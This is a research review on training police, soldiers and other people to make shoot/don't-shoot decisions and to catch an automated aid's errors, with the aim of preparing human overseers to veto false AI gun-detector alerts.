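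In the first test, 21 of Heusler and Sutter's 60 cadets shot an unarmed man, while none of the 97 people in the later trials did. Experience can't fully explain the difference, because the second of those later trials also used cadets. Live ammunition may have made the earlier cadets more nervous. The scenes also differed in important ways. In the earlier videos, the man pointed the harmless object at the cadet as if it were a gun, while in the later ones the suspect took out a wallet to show identification or a phone to call a lawyer. The earlier cadets were told that the man was "most likely armed", while the later participants were told only that the suspect might be. Olma and colleagues ask whether their task was too easy.

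The senior officers improved about as much as the cadets, which suggests that people can still be trained after years of service. But the comparison is between two trials, held in different rooms and more than a year apart.

### Practising restraint at a computer

An officer who recognises a phone after starting to squeeze the trigger has to stop, and better eyesight won't help with that. Psychologists call the ability to stop an action "inhibition", a term that also covers ignoring a distraction. Several groups have tried to strengthen inhibition with repetitive computer exercises, which cost far less than time on a firing range.

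The early results were encouraging. Olma and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Biggs, Cain and Mitroff in which civilians spent several sessions practising either withholding responses to certain items or searching for objects in a display. Those who practised withholding responses later shot fewer civilians in a simulation. In a later study by Hamilton and colleagues, experienced police officers did daily exercises in attention, visual speed and inhibition for four weeks, then performed better in live-fire tests than a comparison group.

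These results went against most research on "brain training". Harris, Wilson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?* that reviews of that research generally find near transfer, an improvement on tasks similar to the trained one, but little or no far transfer to different tasks. They wanted to know whether inhibition training could produce something in between, which they call mid-transfer. They registered their predictions and planned analyses before collecting any data.

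Seventy-three students were randomly assigned to one of two online exercises, each consisting of six half-hour sessions over at most 12 days. Each display showed five pictures of people, and students had to say as fast as possible whether anyone was holding a weapon. For the inhibition group, half of the displays also contained a conspicuous red distractor. The control group did the same search without the distractor. The comparison is unusually strict because both groups spent the same time on nearly the same task and had similar reasons to expect an improvement.

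The test of near transfer was the flanker task, in which people report the direction of a central arrow while ignoring the arrows around it. The shoot/don't-shoot task used the timing of the Dutch cannon experiment. A person appeared on the left or right for half a second, and students had to press the matching key if the person was armed and do nothing otherwise.

Forty-nine students finished the training. On the flanker task, the inhibition group became significantly better at ignoring the outer arrows, while the control group's smaller improvement was not significant. The inhibition group's gain may not be near transfer, because that group started out worse, and unusually poor first scores tend to improve on a second attempt even without training. The two groups did not differ significantly after training.

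On the shoot/don't-shoot task, sensitivity (d′) rose in both groups, and the distractor made no difference to the size of the rise. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about three times as likely if the distractor had no effect on sensitivity as if it had one. The analysis was inconclusive for wrongful shots. Students who improved most during training did not improve more on either test, which also counts against transfer.

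Harris and colleagues' trial used a different kind of training from the 2015 experiment, so it contradicts that experiment less directly than it might seem. Biggs, Cain and Mitroff had people practise not responding, while their less successful comparison group practised visual search. Harris's inhibition group practised visual search with something to ignore, which is closer to what the 2015 comparison group did. Ignoring a red picture and stopping a finger that has begun to move may be different skills. A fair replication would train people to stop and use the same strict kind of control group.

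Harris and colleagues suggest other reasons for their result. Their students worked at home under no pressure, and inhibition training may help only people who are stressed or already skilled. They add that the earlier successes may partly reflect publication bias, because there are so few studies and journals are more likely to publish positive findings. The preregistered result deserves more weight than any single earlier one, but a study of 49 people could have missed a modest benefit.

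Both groups in this trial had also spent about three hours looking for weapons in pictures, and both got better at telling armed people from unarmed ones. The improvement might have come from practice at identifying weapons, which Johnson and colleagues recommend, or from taking the test twice. The trial had no third group that took the tests without any training, so the cause is unclear.

### From seven to none

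The largest reduction in wrongful shots comes from a study with no comparison group. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2021) followed 24 American soldiers and marines through a close-combat course. The course used force-on-force training, in which trainees fire painful but non-lethal rounds at each other. In the central exercise, held after midnight, two trainees faced each other without cover and exchanged fire repeatedly until an instructor was satisfied with their resilience. The exercise lasted 28 minutes on average, including pauses, and each man was hit about 69 times.

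Before and after the course, each trainee also cleared a building containing three role players. One was armed and hostile, one was unarmed but aggressive, and one was unarmed and passive. Before the course, seven of the 24 trainees shot at least one unarmed person. Five shot only the aggressive one, one shot only the passive one, and one shot both. After the course, none shot an unarmed person. All of them shot the armed man both times, so they had not simply become reluctant to fire, though he may have been too obvious a threat to reveal a slight reluctance.

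The researchers say that they can't attribute the improvement to the training. Trainees who had been through the building once knew that it might contain unarmed people, and those who had shot one had a particular reason to be careful the next time. Heusler and Sutter's traditional group suggests how large such an effect can be. Its wrongful shots fell from 10 to 2 among 25 cadets after a lesson about squares and circles. A second attempt might well produce a fall from seven to none among 24 trainees without any useful training.

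Another reason for doubt is that the midnight exercise involved no decision about whether to shoot, because the opponent was always armed and firing. If trainees did learn restraint, they may have learned it elsewhere on the course or from discussing their mistakes.

The statistics are also less reliable than they appear. Biggs and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, but an exact test gives about 0.016 for seven people changing in one direction and none in the other. They also say one man missed the final assessment because of illness, yet they report results for all 24.

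Biggs and colleagues suggest using the exercise to find people who need more training. Right after it, trainees estimated how long it had lasted, how many rounds they had fired and how many rounds had hit them. Most estimates were too low, and the men who had shot an unarmed person before the course underestimated most. Scoring one standard deviation lower on these estimates was associated with 93 times the odds of having shot an unarmed person. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 to more than 5,000, because only seven men had made that error. An organisation could easily ask overseers what they remember of a busy shift, but this result is too uncertain to justify taking away anyone's authority to veto.

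### Looking for another explanation: the Chicago trial

The strongest evidence that training can change decisions in real police work comes from Situational Decision-making (Sit-D), a course that devoted little time to spotting weapons. Dube, MacArthur and Shah developed the course and tested it with 2,070 Chicago police officers in *A Cognitive View of Policing* (2023), later published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* (2025). They randomly assigned 1,059 of the officers to Sit-D, and the rest took other courses from the department's usual programme.

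Dube and colleagues start from the idea that officers under pressure settle on one reading of a situation too early. An officer who sees something glint in a man's hand in a dark alley may take it for a weapon and stop considering that it could be a bottle or a phone. The course taught officers to notice when a situation was stressing them, calm down with breathing exercises, and then think of more than one explanation, more than one response and the consequences of each. It kept returning to the question "What else could I be missing?"

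Officers also learned the names of common "thinking traps", such as catastrophising (assuming the worst), confirmation bias (which Taylor blames for the effect of wrong dispatches) and anchoring (sticking to a first impression after the situation has changed). In an exercise called the "camera view", officers described only what a camera would record, such as a man putting his hand in his pocket, and left out inferences, such as that he means to attack.

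The course consisted of four four-hour sessions, usually several weeks apart, so officers could try the ideas on patrol and discuss them at the next session. Officers also completed about 12 exercises in a screen simulator. Roughly 60% of these turned out to be threatening, a share meant to avoid teaching officers that the world is safer than it is. After each exercise, trainers asked officers what they had thought was happening, what evidence they had for it and what else it could have been. Chicago recruits had trained on simulators since 2014, so the discussion after each exercise was the main new element.

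About four months after the course, 1,696 officers from both groups took a set of tests. In one, they watched a driver jump out of his car during a police stop and listed possible reasons. Trained officers gave a more varied list, though not a longer one, and were more likely to suggest that the driver needed help. In another, officers looked at photographs of ambiguous scenes, sometimes for only three seconds, and decided whether someone was committing a crime. Trained officers remembered more details that counted against their decision. They also decided faster, although the researchers had expected them to be slower.

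That last result is encouraging for overseers with only seconds to decide, because it suggests that considering alternatives needn't take extra time. But the decision timer started only after officers had seen the photograph, so they may have done some of their thinking while looking at it.

The test closest to the problem of a wrong first report used a two-part video in which a man fired at someone, then dropped his gun and raised his hands. When he surrendered, trained officers lowered their assessment of the threat, and the level of force they thought appropriate, by more than the others did. They were better at giving up a judgement that had been right a moment earlier, but nobody tested whether they were also better at giving up one that had been wrong from the start.

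Officers then completed three simulator scenarios, which instructors scored without knowing who had taken the course. Trained officers gave more verbal directions. They were also more likely than the other group to shoot people who posed a direct and deadly threat, and about as likely to shoot people who did not. The higher H and similar F point to better discrimination, but trained officers were no better at holding fire. They had also spent more time in the simulator recently, which the researchers accept could have helped.

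### What changed on the street

Dube and colleagues also compared the two groups' police records for the four months after training. The monthly figures below come from *A Cognitive Training to Improve Police Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of the journal version by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

| | Comparison officers | Trained officers |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of non-lethal force, per 1,000 officers | 38.1 | 29.3 |
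| Discretionary arrests, per 1,000 officers | 36.9 | 28.4 |
| Days off because of injury, per officer | 1.18 | 0.61 |

Use of force fell by 23%. So did discretionary arrests, which are for offences such as disorderly conduct or disobeying an officer that the officer could usually have handled another way. Arrests of Black people for any offence fell by 11%, with no similar change for other groups, although the course hardly mentioned race. Judging by an overall index of activity, trained officers made as many traffic stops and recovered as many guns and vehicles, so the reductions did not come from doing less work.

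J-PAL marks the drop in use of force as significant only at the 10% level, which is weaker evidence than for discretionary arrests (5%) or injuries (1%). The drop amounts to about 38 fewer recorded uses of force over four months among the 1,059 officers assigned to the course. The injury estimate is also uncertain, because the researchers had not listed injuries in their original analysis plan and a few long absences can have a large effect on average days off. If the estimate is right, the savings from fewer injuries alone exceeded the course's cost of $807 to $864 per officer.

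The trial can't show whether the course prevents wrongful shootings, because all 2,070 officers together used lethal force only 20 times in the following year, far too few to compare. The force that did decline ranged from wristlocks to Tasers, and much of it probably arose from arguments, not from mistaking a phone for a gun. An officer who stops taking insults personally may use less force without getting better at identifying objects.

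The trial also doesn't show which part of the course worked, because officers got breathing exercises, lessons on bias, simulator practice and long discussions together. The researchers were evaluating their own course, so an independent replication would help. One may be possible in Ohio, where a state commission unanimously approved a recommendation to include Sit-D in police training across the state. If departments there started the training at different times, in random order, researchers could compare the early ones with the later ones.

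### How far and how long the gains carry

These trials vary widely in how much the test differed from the training. Heusler and Sutter's cadets trained on photographs of people with objects and were tested on videos of people with objects. Harris's students trained by finding weapons in a display and were tested on pressing a key for an armed person. Chicago's officers had to apply a classroom lesson on patrol, a much bigger change, yet their trial produced the most important gains.

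One possible explanation is that the Chicago training taught officers a strategy they could apply deliberately in many situations, while Harris and colleagues tried to strengthen a general mental capacity through repetition. Chicago officers also used the strategy at work between sessions. No trial has compared the two approaches, so this remains a guess. If it is right, overseers would gain more from learning to ask what else an object could be, and practising this on real alerts, than from a general attention game.

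The evidence on wrongful shots and on lasting effects is thinner.

| Trial | Comparison group | Wrongful shots after training | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heusler and Sutter, 60 cadets | Traditional firearms lesson | Fell about equally in both groups | Same day |
| Olma and colleagues, 45 senior officers | Traditional firearms training | None before or after | Same day |
| Olma and colleagues, 52 cadets | Traditional firearms training | None before or after | Same day |
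| Harris and colleagues, 49 students | Same search without a distractor | No clear difference between groups | One month |
| Biggs and colleagues, 24 soldiers and marines | None | Fell from seven people to none | End of the course |
| Dube and colleagues, 2,070 officers | Other police courses | No clear difference in the simulator | Four months in the simulator, 12 months in police records |

Among the trials in the table that had a comparison group, none found that its training clearly reduced wrongful shots more than the alternative did. The clearest gains were in shooting armed people sooner or more reliably. For an overseer who can veto AI recommendations, the equivalent would be accepting correct alerts more quickly and more often, which is valuable but is a different skill from rejecting false ones.

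Same-day tests can't show whether a skill lasts. Harris's students were still better at the shoot/don't-shoot task a month later than they had been at the start, but both groups had improved equally. In Chicago, the effects seem to have weakened over the year. From the fifth month on, the reduction in force was no longer statistically significant. The reduction in discretionary arrests was significant in months five to eight only before correction for multiple tests, and not at all in months nine to 12. But the later estimates are so imprecise that they don't differ significantly from the early ones, so we can't tell from the trial when the benefit ended, or whether it did. Dube and colleagues recommend refresher courses. The best interval is unknown, but an employer could find it by randomly assigning groups to refreshers after three, six or nine months.

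None of these trials trained anyone to reject a machine's claim. The German trials came closest, unintentionally, because their briefings told participants that the suspect was probably or possibly armed. In about half the scenes the suspect was unarmed, so holding fire meant overriding the warning. But everyone got the same warning, nobody learned how often such warnings are right, and neither lesson taught participants how much weight to give it.

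## How realistic the scenario must be

None of these trials includes an exercise for practising vetoes, so an employer would have to build one and decide how realistic to make it. Realism can be expensive. Live role-play needs a building, actors and safe weapons, and full-body virtual reality needs a large hall and someone to run the system. Many studies show that realistic scenarios raise people's heart rates or feel stressful, but far fewer show that people who train in them do better at the real task.

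### Kinds of fidelity

*A Framework for the Testing and Validation of Simulated Environments in Experimentation and Training* (Harris, Bird and colleagues, 2020) divides fidelity, or closeness to the real task, into several kinds. Physical fidelity covers how things look, sound and behave. A simulator has psychological fidelity if it makes the same demands on perception and thought as the real task. In a good driving simulator, for example, drivers have to watch pedestrians and road signs with about the same effort as on a real road. Emotional fidelity means that people feel similar stress, fear or excitement. Ergonomic fidelity concerns movement, which matters for a golf swing but hardly at all for clicking "confirm".

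A simulator can have one kind of fidelity without another. Suppose a gun-alert exercise shows a detailed school corridor in which every gun is large and well lit, but the real cameras show small, blurred shapes. The exercise has high physical fidelity but low psychological fidelity. A grainy recording from one of those cameras, played on a cheap laptop, might train analysts better.

Harris and colleagues propose that a simulator's psychological, emotional and ergonomic fidelity directly affects how well training transfers to the real task. They think visual detail matters mainly because trainees may not take a crude simulator seriously. They base this on theories of learning and studies from fields such as sport and surgery, but they did not test the proposal as a whole.

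### How to test a simulator

One way to test a simulator is to check whether people who are good at the real job also do better in it, and whether novices improve with practice. A simulator of prostate surgery passed this test, because experienced surgeons removed more tissue than novices, and the novices then improved. Harris and colleagues recommend tests like this over asking users whether the simulator seems realistic. Asking users is easier, but Harris and colleagues think the answers probably have no relation to how much people learn.

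Another test of a simulator is whether people behave in it as they would in the real task. Simulators can fail this test in ways that users might not notice. Expert surgeons shifted their gaze more often during real operations than in virtual ones, and players of virtual table tennis made larger, faster strokes than they did at a real table. The final test is whether practice in the simulator improves performance outside it.

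A recent experiment with soldiers illustrates how much comparing experts with novices can establish. *A virtual reality test to evaluate dismounted soldiers' cognitive and psychomotor performance* (Koedijk, Landman and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 members of Dutch special forces with 17 soldiers trained to support such units. Each soldier wore a headset and body sensors, carried a replica rifle and pistol, and cleared eight virtual scenes alone. Some of the people in the scenes were armed. Expert raters recorded whether the soldier made certain checks, such as looking into a blind spot before walking past it. The soldiers repeated the test the next morning after a night without sleep.

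The special forces made 71.6% of the checks, compared with 56.5% for the support soldiers. They also fired fewer wrongful shots, averaging 0.27 compared with 0.88. The test therefore distinguishes the two groups, but they differed in selection, age and experience as well as training, so we can't tell which of these explains the difference in scores. The researchers also didn't measure whether practising in the simulator made anyone better at clearing real rooms.

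Some of the measures were also unreliable. Soldiers' scores for the checks correlated only moderately between the two days (0.43), and their response times did not correlate significantly (0.26). Guns sometimes came into view slowly or at the edge of the headset's display, which made it hard to decide when to start timing the response. A veto simulator would avoid this problem, because software can record exactly when an alert appears and when the analyst clicks.

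Losing a night's sleep had no significant effect on any measure, perhaps because practice made up for tiredness. The support soldiers also tended to shoot faster the second time. Koedijk and colleagues suspect the soldiers had learned that the virtual people often carried guns, and recommend having some carry phones instead.

### Virtual, screen and live scenarios compared

*Virtual reality training for police officers* (2023) compares virtual and live training for 237 Dutch officers. In the live scenario, which lasted about 40 minutes, 12 to 16 officers guarded a lawyer's office until two gunmen attacked it. In virtual reality, smaller groups patrolled around a building in three scenarios of about six minutes each. The researchers had heart rates for 54 officers and ratings of effort and stress for 114.

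| | Live | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|
| Average heart rate, beats per minute | 89 | 91 |
| Peak heart rate, beats per minute | 137 | 126 |
| Mental effort, on a scale up to 150 | 46.1 | 52.6 |

The differences in peak heart rate and effort were statistically significant, but those in average heart rate and perceived stress were not. The lower peak in virtual reality may not mean the officers were less afraid, because they were not allowed to run in the headsets. The extra effort is not necessarily a benefit, because some of it may have gone into coping with the equipment, as suggested by the fact that officers who felt dizzy or unwell reported more effort and frequent gamers reported less. The study did not score the officers' decisions.

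*No pain, no gain* (2023) compares a headset system with a five-screen simulator, using 219 officers in Zurich. Half of them wore a device that could give an electric shock when a suspect shot them. Without the device, officers rated the headset scenario about 8 points more stressful than the screen scenarios on a 100-point scale. The device raised stress ratings by about 11 points on the screens but made no difference in the headset. Only 8% of the officers wearing it received a shock in the headset scenario, compared with 64% on the screens. Everyone also used the headset first, in groups of four with rifles, then worked in pairs with their own pistols on the screens. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the display.

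The closest match between live and virtual scenarios comes from Martaindale, Sandel and colleagues (2023), in *Can a Virtual Reality Training Scenario Elicit Similar Stress Response*. They filmed a 50-second live exercise with a 360-degree camera and had it rebuilt in virtual reality. In both versions, a student playing a police officer passed wounded victims and shot a gunman who was firing at someone. Two stress markers in saliva rose by similar amounts in the 31 students who did it live and the 27 who did it in a headset. But the study was only large enough to detect big differences, students were not randomly assigned, and the two groups took part about 18 months apart. The gunman was also an obvious threat, so the exercise hardly tested judgement.

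Heart rate can be a poor guide even to stress. Muñoz, Lavoie and Pope (2024) report in *Psychophysiological insights and user perspectives* that ten American officers averaged 89 beats a minute while standing still in virtual-reality equipment and 105 while dealing with a man in a mental health crisis. Some of that rise could have come from moving and talking. The researchers think virtual reality is promising for teaching de-escalation, but they gave each officer only one session and did not measure the officers' skills beforehand.

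Adding frightening events may not keep stress high. In *Testing the applicability of a virtual reality simulation platform for stress training*, cadets went through a four-phase scenario. Their bodily stress rose significantly only in the first phase and had returned to its starting level by the third and fourth, which the designers had meant to be the most stressful. The researchers conclude that only the novelty of the scenario had raised the cadets' stress.

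In *Linking Emotional Reactivity Between Laboratory Tasks and Immersive Environments*, Roy, Wasylyshyn and colleagues (2019) measured decisions in a five-screen simulator and analysed results from 25 men, mostly infantry soldiers. In each of 256 trials, two figures appeared for two seconds, and in half of the trials one of them was a gunman. Failing to shoot the gunman and shooting a harmless person both counted as errors. The men were right in 87% of trials when a belt vibrated after errors, and in 84% when it gave an electric shock instead. Emotional realism can therefore affect decisions, at least slightly, but the experiment doesn't show whether practising with shocks would help anyone resist that effect.

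A few studies have tested whether skills carry over from virtual training to real tasks. According to *Virtual reality training for police officers*, Bertram and colleagues (2015) found that virtual and live training had similar effects on a complex real-life task. In *The effect of virtual reality simulation on police officers' performance and recovery*, Binsch, Oudejans and colleagues (2022) studied 46 officers, some of whom prepared for a real surveillance task in a virtual model of the venue. Those officers performed better and recovered faster. Studies like these provide the right kind of evidence, but learning a building's layout is very different from learning to reject a false report.

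### Simple simulators that train as well

Medical schools have tested the value of realism more directly, by randomly assigning trainees to elaborate or simple equipment. *High-fidelity is not superior to low-fidelity simulation but leads to overconfidence* (Massoth, Röder and colleagues, 2019) compared the two among 135 medical students learning advanced life support. Theoretical knowledge improved in both groups. The elaborate simulation gave no overall advantage, and it made students overconfident. An overconfident analyst might stop checking other camera angles, so a veto course should ask trainees how sure they are and compare their confidence with their results.

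*Improving Patient Safety through Simulation Training in Anesthesiology* describes similar results. In one trial, trainees learned to insert a breathing tube using either a simple or an elaborate model, with 14 people in each group, and did about equally well afterwards. In another, doctors trained on different simulators and then gave epidurals to real patients. Observers who watched videos of the procedures, without knowing which simulator each doctor had used, found no significant difference. The second trial is especially useful because it measured performance on the real task.

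Realism may still help despite these results, because a trial with 14 people in each group is likely to detect only a very large difference, of about one standard deviation. Many of the medical trials also don't show what happens over time. *The effect of simulator fidelity on procedure skill training* (Lefor, Harada and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 17 randomised studies, 13 of which evaluated trainees only once.

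More elaborate displays can make a task harder. *Enhancing Military Training Using Extended Reality* (Boyce, Thomson and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people understood military tactics shown on a tablet, on a sand table or as 3D images in a headset. People using the headset were slower and less accurate, and found the task more demanding.

Technology may help most when it allows practice that real life can't provide. Harris and colleagues cite a study in which virtual batting practice improved baseball players more than real batting practice did, but only when the program kept adjusting the difficulty to each player's skill. A gun-alert exercise could adapt in the same way on an ordinary screen, starting with clear images and moving to harder ones as the trainee improves.

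### The case for realism

Jenkins, Semple and Bennell, in *An evidence-based approach to critical incident scenario development*, argue that training transfers better the more it resembles the job. They note that officers hit the target with about 85% of their shots in handgun tests but typically with only 15% to 35% in critical incidents. This shows that handgun tests are a poor guide to performance in a gunfight, but not how much more realistic training would narrow the gap.

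They also cite a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which stress exposure training improved performance moderately (a correlation of about 0.3). But this training combines realistic practice with lessons about stress and how to control it, so the improvement can't be attributed to realism alone. Jenkins and colleagues recommend starting with less realism and adding more as trainees become competent, because too much stress can interfere with learning. One of the stressors they list is unreliable information from a dispatcher, which is similar to a machine's false alarm.

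Exercises with live weapons or live opponents provide some support for realistic training. *Shoot or don't shoot* reports that cadets seemed more cautious and alert with live ammunition than they usually were with non-lethal equipment, but no group did the same test with replica weapons. The Dutch officers who practised under return fire aimed better under fire afterwards, but that exercise didn't test their judgement.

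Even live actors may not make a decision realistic. In the close-combat assessment by Biggs and colleagues, the unarmed role players had instructions to obey every command. A frightened bystander might instead freeze or reach for a phone, and officers most need good judgement in those moments.

### What a veto simulator would have to reproduce

An analyst already works at a screen, so a trainer could cheaply achieve high physical fidelity by replaying recorded alerts on the analyst's workstation. Jenkins and colleagues recommend first listing the skills a job requires, then writing "trigger events" that give trainees a chance to show each one. For a gun-alert analyst, one event could be an alert about an umbrella, and another could be a real rifle half hidden by a coat. The evidence for this method is thin. In one trial, six military pilots who trained this way met 82% of the performance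 criteria, compared with 74% for six who did not.

Nobody seems to have tested a simulator built for practising vetoes. The table separates what related experiments support from what is only inference.

| What to reproduce | What studies support | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's display | Boyce and colleagues found that the type of display affected accuracy | Trainees should see the same image size, sharpness and alert box as at work |
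| The time limit | People choosing uncrewed vehicles used advice less accurately with 12 seconds than with 25 | The limit should match the time analysts really have |
| The evidence for checking | People deferred less to advice about aircraft they could see than to a robot they couldn't check, though the tasks differed in other ways | Trainees should have the same camera angles, zoom and replay as at work |
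| The machine's pattern of errors | Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms and misses changed people's behaviour in different ways | Errors should come from the records of the actual detector |
| The consequences of a wrong veto | Johnson and colleagues changed people's decisions by changing the points at stake | Trainees should see what follows a wrong veto and expect to answer for it |

The training cases need to include harmless ones, because those call for a veto. *Identifying psychophysiological indices of expert vs. novice performance in deadly force judgment* describes 60 realistic video scenarios based on 30 years of incidents in which officers were killed or assaulted. In 35% of the scenarios, officers did not need to use deadly force, for example because a suspect who seemed threatening was unarmed. A trainer who collected only famous school shootings would have no cases like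 these. The detector's own log is a better source, provided that someone has established which alerts were right. The log won't contain guns that the detector missed, so the trainer would have to find or stage those cases separately.

Consequences are harder to simulate. In the experiment by Roy and colleagues, the belt gave the same shock for both kinds of error, but at work a wrong veto and a commission error harm different people in different ways. The exercise could continue the video until the armed man entered the school after a wrong veto, and show police pointing guns at a pupil with an umbrella after a commission error. Showing only the first outcome would probably teach trainees to accept every alert. A review by a named supervisor could add some fear of blame.

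Training could probably leave out the headset, the recoil and the pain, since an analyst's job involves none of them. A monitoring centre could test how much of the remaining realism it needs by randomly assigning new analysts to practise either on a laptop or in a full copy of the control room. Some weeks later, it could add the same alerts, already known to be correct or false, to both groups' real queues and compare how many of each kind the groups accepted.

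## Exposing trainees to a machine's errors

A veto exercise needs a machine that is sometimes wrong, so its designer must decide how often and how it errs. In error exposure training, the designer makes the machine err on purpose so that trainees can practice catching its mistakes. The main argument for this training is that someone who has only seen a machine succeed has had no practice at rejecting its advice, and ordinary work may never provide any. Slides from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, describe "black swan" failures so rare that a typical user never encounters one.

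Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran the most useful experiments on error exposure. Engineering students looked after a simulated spacecraft. The task involved no weapons, and a decision typically took 20 to 30 seconds rather than two or three. But like overseers, the students had to check a machine's output against other evidence and then accept or reject it.

### The simulated spacecraft

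The simulation, AutoCAMS, represents the life-support system of a spacecraft. Five subsystems control oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, and they run without intervention until a valve sticks or a sensor fails. A red alarm then comes on, and an automated aid names the fault. The student sends a repair order, which takes 60 seconds to work. If the order was wrong, the alarm stays red, and the student must control the subsystem by hand and try again.

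Checking the aid takes effort. Tank levels, flow rates and graphs stay hidden until the student clicks on them, and each disappears after ten seconds. Two to four readings are enough to test most diagnoses, but for the hardest faults the student must also adjust the system and watch what happens. Meanwhile, the student must record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at random. The computer logs every click, so the researchers know which readings each student opened before deciding.

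The aid can fail in two ways. It can miss a fault, which can lead to an omission error, or it can raise the alarm but name the wrong fault, which can lead to a commission error. The student has to reject a wrong diagnosis, as with a false alarm, even though a real fault exists.

Before they used the aid, students spent about four hours learning to find and repair faults without it, so they had the knowledge to catch its mistakes.

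### Practice with misses

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested the effect of exposing trainees to an aid's misses. They recruited 24 students and excluded one for not following instructions. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, half the students used an aid that caught all ten faults. The other half used one that missed two of the ten, and the experimenter gave them feedback on which faults they had detected. All the students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the 10th and 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

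| | Warning only | Warning and practice with misses |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Readings opened per minute when there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The percentages for the first miss are consistent with eight of ten students in one group and two of 11 in the other. With groups this small, the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 62 points, but the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is also clear evidence against relying on warnings, since the students who overlooked the fault had received one.

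By the second miss, the gap had almost closed. The warned students seem to have learned about as much from a single miss during the test as the others had learned from the training. The training let students learn this where a mistake did no harm. That would be a modest benefit in a job where misses are frequent and have minor consequences, but it is most of what a course could achieve where an analyst may only ever encounter one missed gun.

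Practice with misses didn't help trainees catch a wrong diagnosis, which about three quarters of both groups followed. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't check the rest of the system any more than others when there was no alarm. In a third experiment, 45 people had 3.5 hours of training and a test a week later. Those who had trained with an aid prone to misses also showed very high automation bias when it gave a wrong diagnosis.

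Practice with one type of error therefore seems to protect mainly against that type. This makes sense because catching a miss requires people to keep watching when the machine gives no alert, while catching a wrong diagnosis requires them to check the evidence closely after the machine has given its answer. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) draws a similar distinction between missing advice, which exposes complacency, and incorrect advice, which triggers automation bias. A course for gun-alert analysts that used only footage of guns the detector had missed would probably make them watch the screens more closely when there was no alert, but leave them just as likely as before to confirm an alert triggered by an umbrella.

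### One early wrong diagnosis

Exposure to wrong diagnoses matters more for vetoes, and the group tested it in a larger experiment. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey) first reported the experiment, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes it more fully. This time the aid carried out the whole repair as soon as the student confirmed its diagnosis, so rejecting the diagnosis vetoed the entire repair.

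All 88 students practised with an aid that was always right and received a warning that it could be wrong. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups of 22. In the main session, the first diagnosis was wrong for only two of the groups. After either five or 20 correct diagnoses, every group received a wrong one, and the researchers counted how many students followed it.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
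|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier wrong diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

A fall from 20.4% to 4.5% is large for such a simple intervention, but it is based on only 11 errors. Manzey and colleagues report a p-value below 0.03, while an exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 0.05. The margin of error on the 16-point difference is about 13 points either way.

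The column for 20 correct diagnoses is less encouraging, with three errors against two. The counts are too small to show that the protection wears off as the machine goes on being right, and the students' checking behaviour suggests that it does not. Over all four half-hour blocks, those who had met an early error opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap did not shrink significantly. But that covers only two hours, and an analyst who sees one deliberate error in a January course may be checking less carefully by June.

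Students' trust in the aid, as they rated it, dropped sharply after the early error and took roughly 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking stayed near its peak even as their trust returned. Trust ratings are therefore a poor substitute for recording what trainees check.

The published results don't include how often students shown an early error went on to reject correct diagnoses. These students didn't take significantly longer to decide, which suggests that they hadn't become generally suspicious. Without the rate of wrong vetoes, though, we can't calculate sensitivity (d′) or tell how much of the gain came from a stricter criterion for accepting diagnoses.

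The error rates depend heavily on the set-up. Across the group's experiments with this simulation, the share of students who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from about 20% to 75%, so the direction of the effect is a better guide for trainers than the 4.5% figure.

### Looking without seeing

Some students followed wrong advice because they skipped part of the check. Others opened every reading they needed and still accepted the aid's diagnosis, even though each reading contradicted it.

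Manzey and colleagues ran an experiment with 56 students, 42 of whom had a diagnostic aid. While the aids were right, almost 100% of these students' diagnoses were correct, compared with about 91% for students without an aid. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 followed it, whereas only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Of the 18, seven had checked incompletely and 11 had looked at everything.

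The log may help explain what happened to those 11. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they usually did, while those who missed it spent about as long as they did on any other fault, perhaps because nothing on the screen surprised them.

In the study of 88 people, the researchers therefore stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the wrong advice, six without checking everything. Of the five who had checked everything, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been far below normal. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could give no clear reason. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis,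 only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. The students kept checking, as they had been trained to, but stopped taking in the results.

The evidence leaves some room for doubt. People who have just accepted a diagnosis may reconstruct their memory to fit it, so a wrong report afterwards doesn't prove that they saw wrongly at the time. People may also have looked longer because they had already noticed the contradiction, in which case telling them to look longer wouldn't help. And the evidence from direct questioning comes from only four students. Still, the idea fits Taylor's officers, who didn't seem to know that the dispatcher's report had influenced them.

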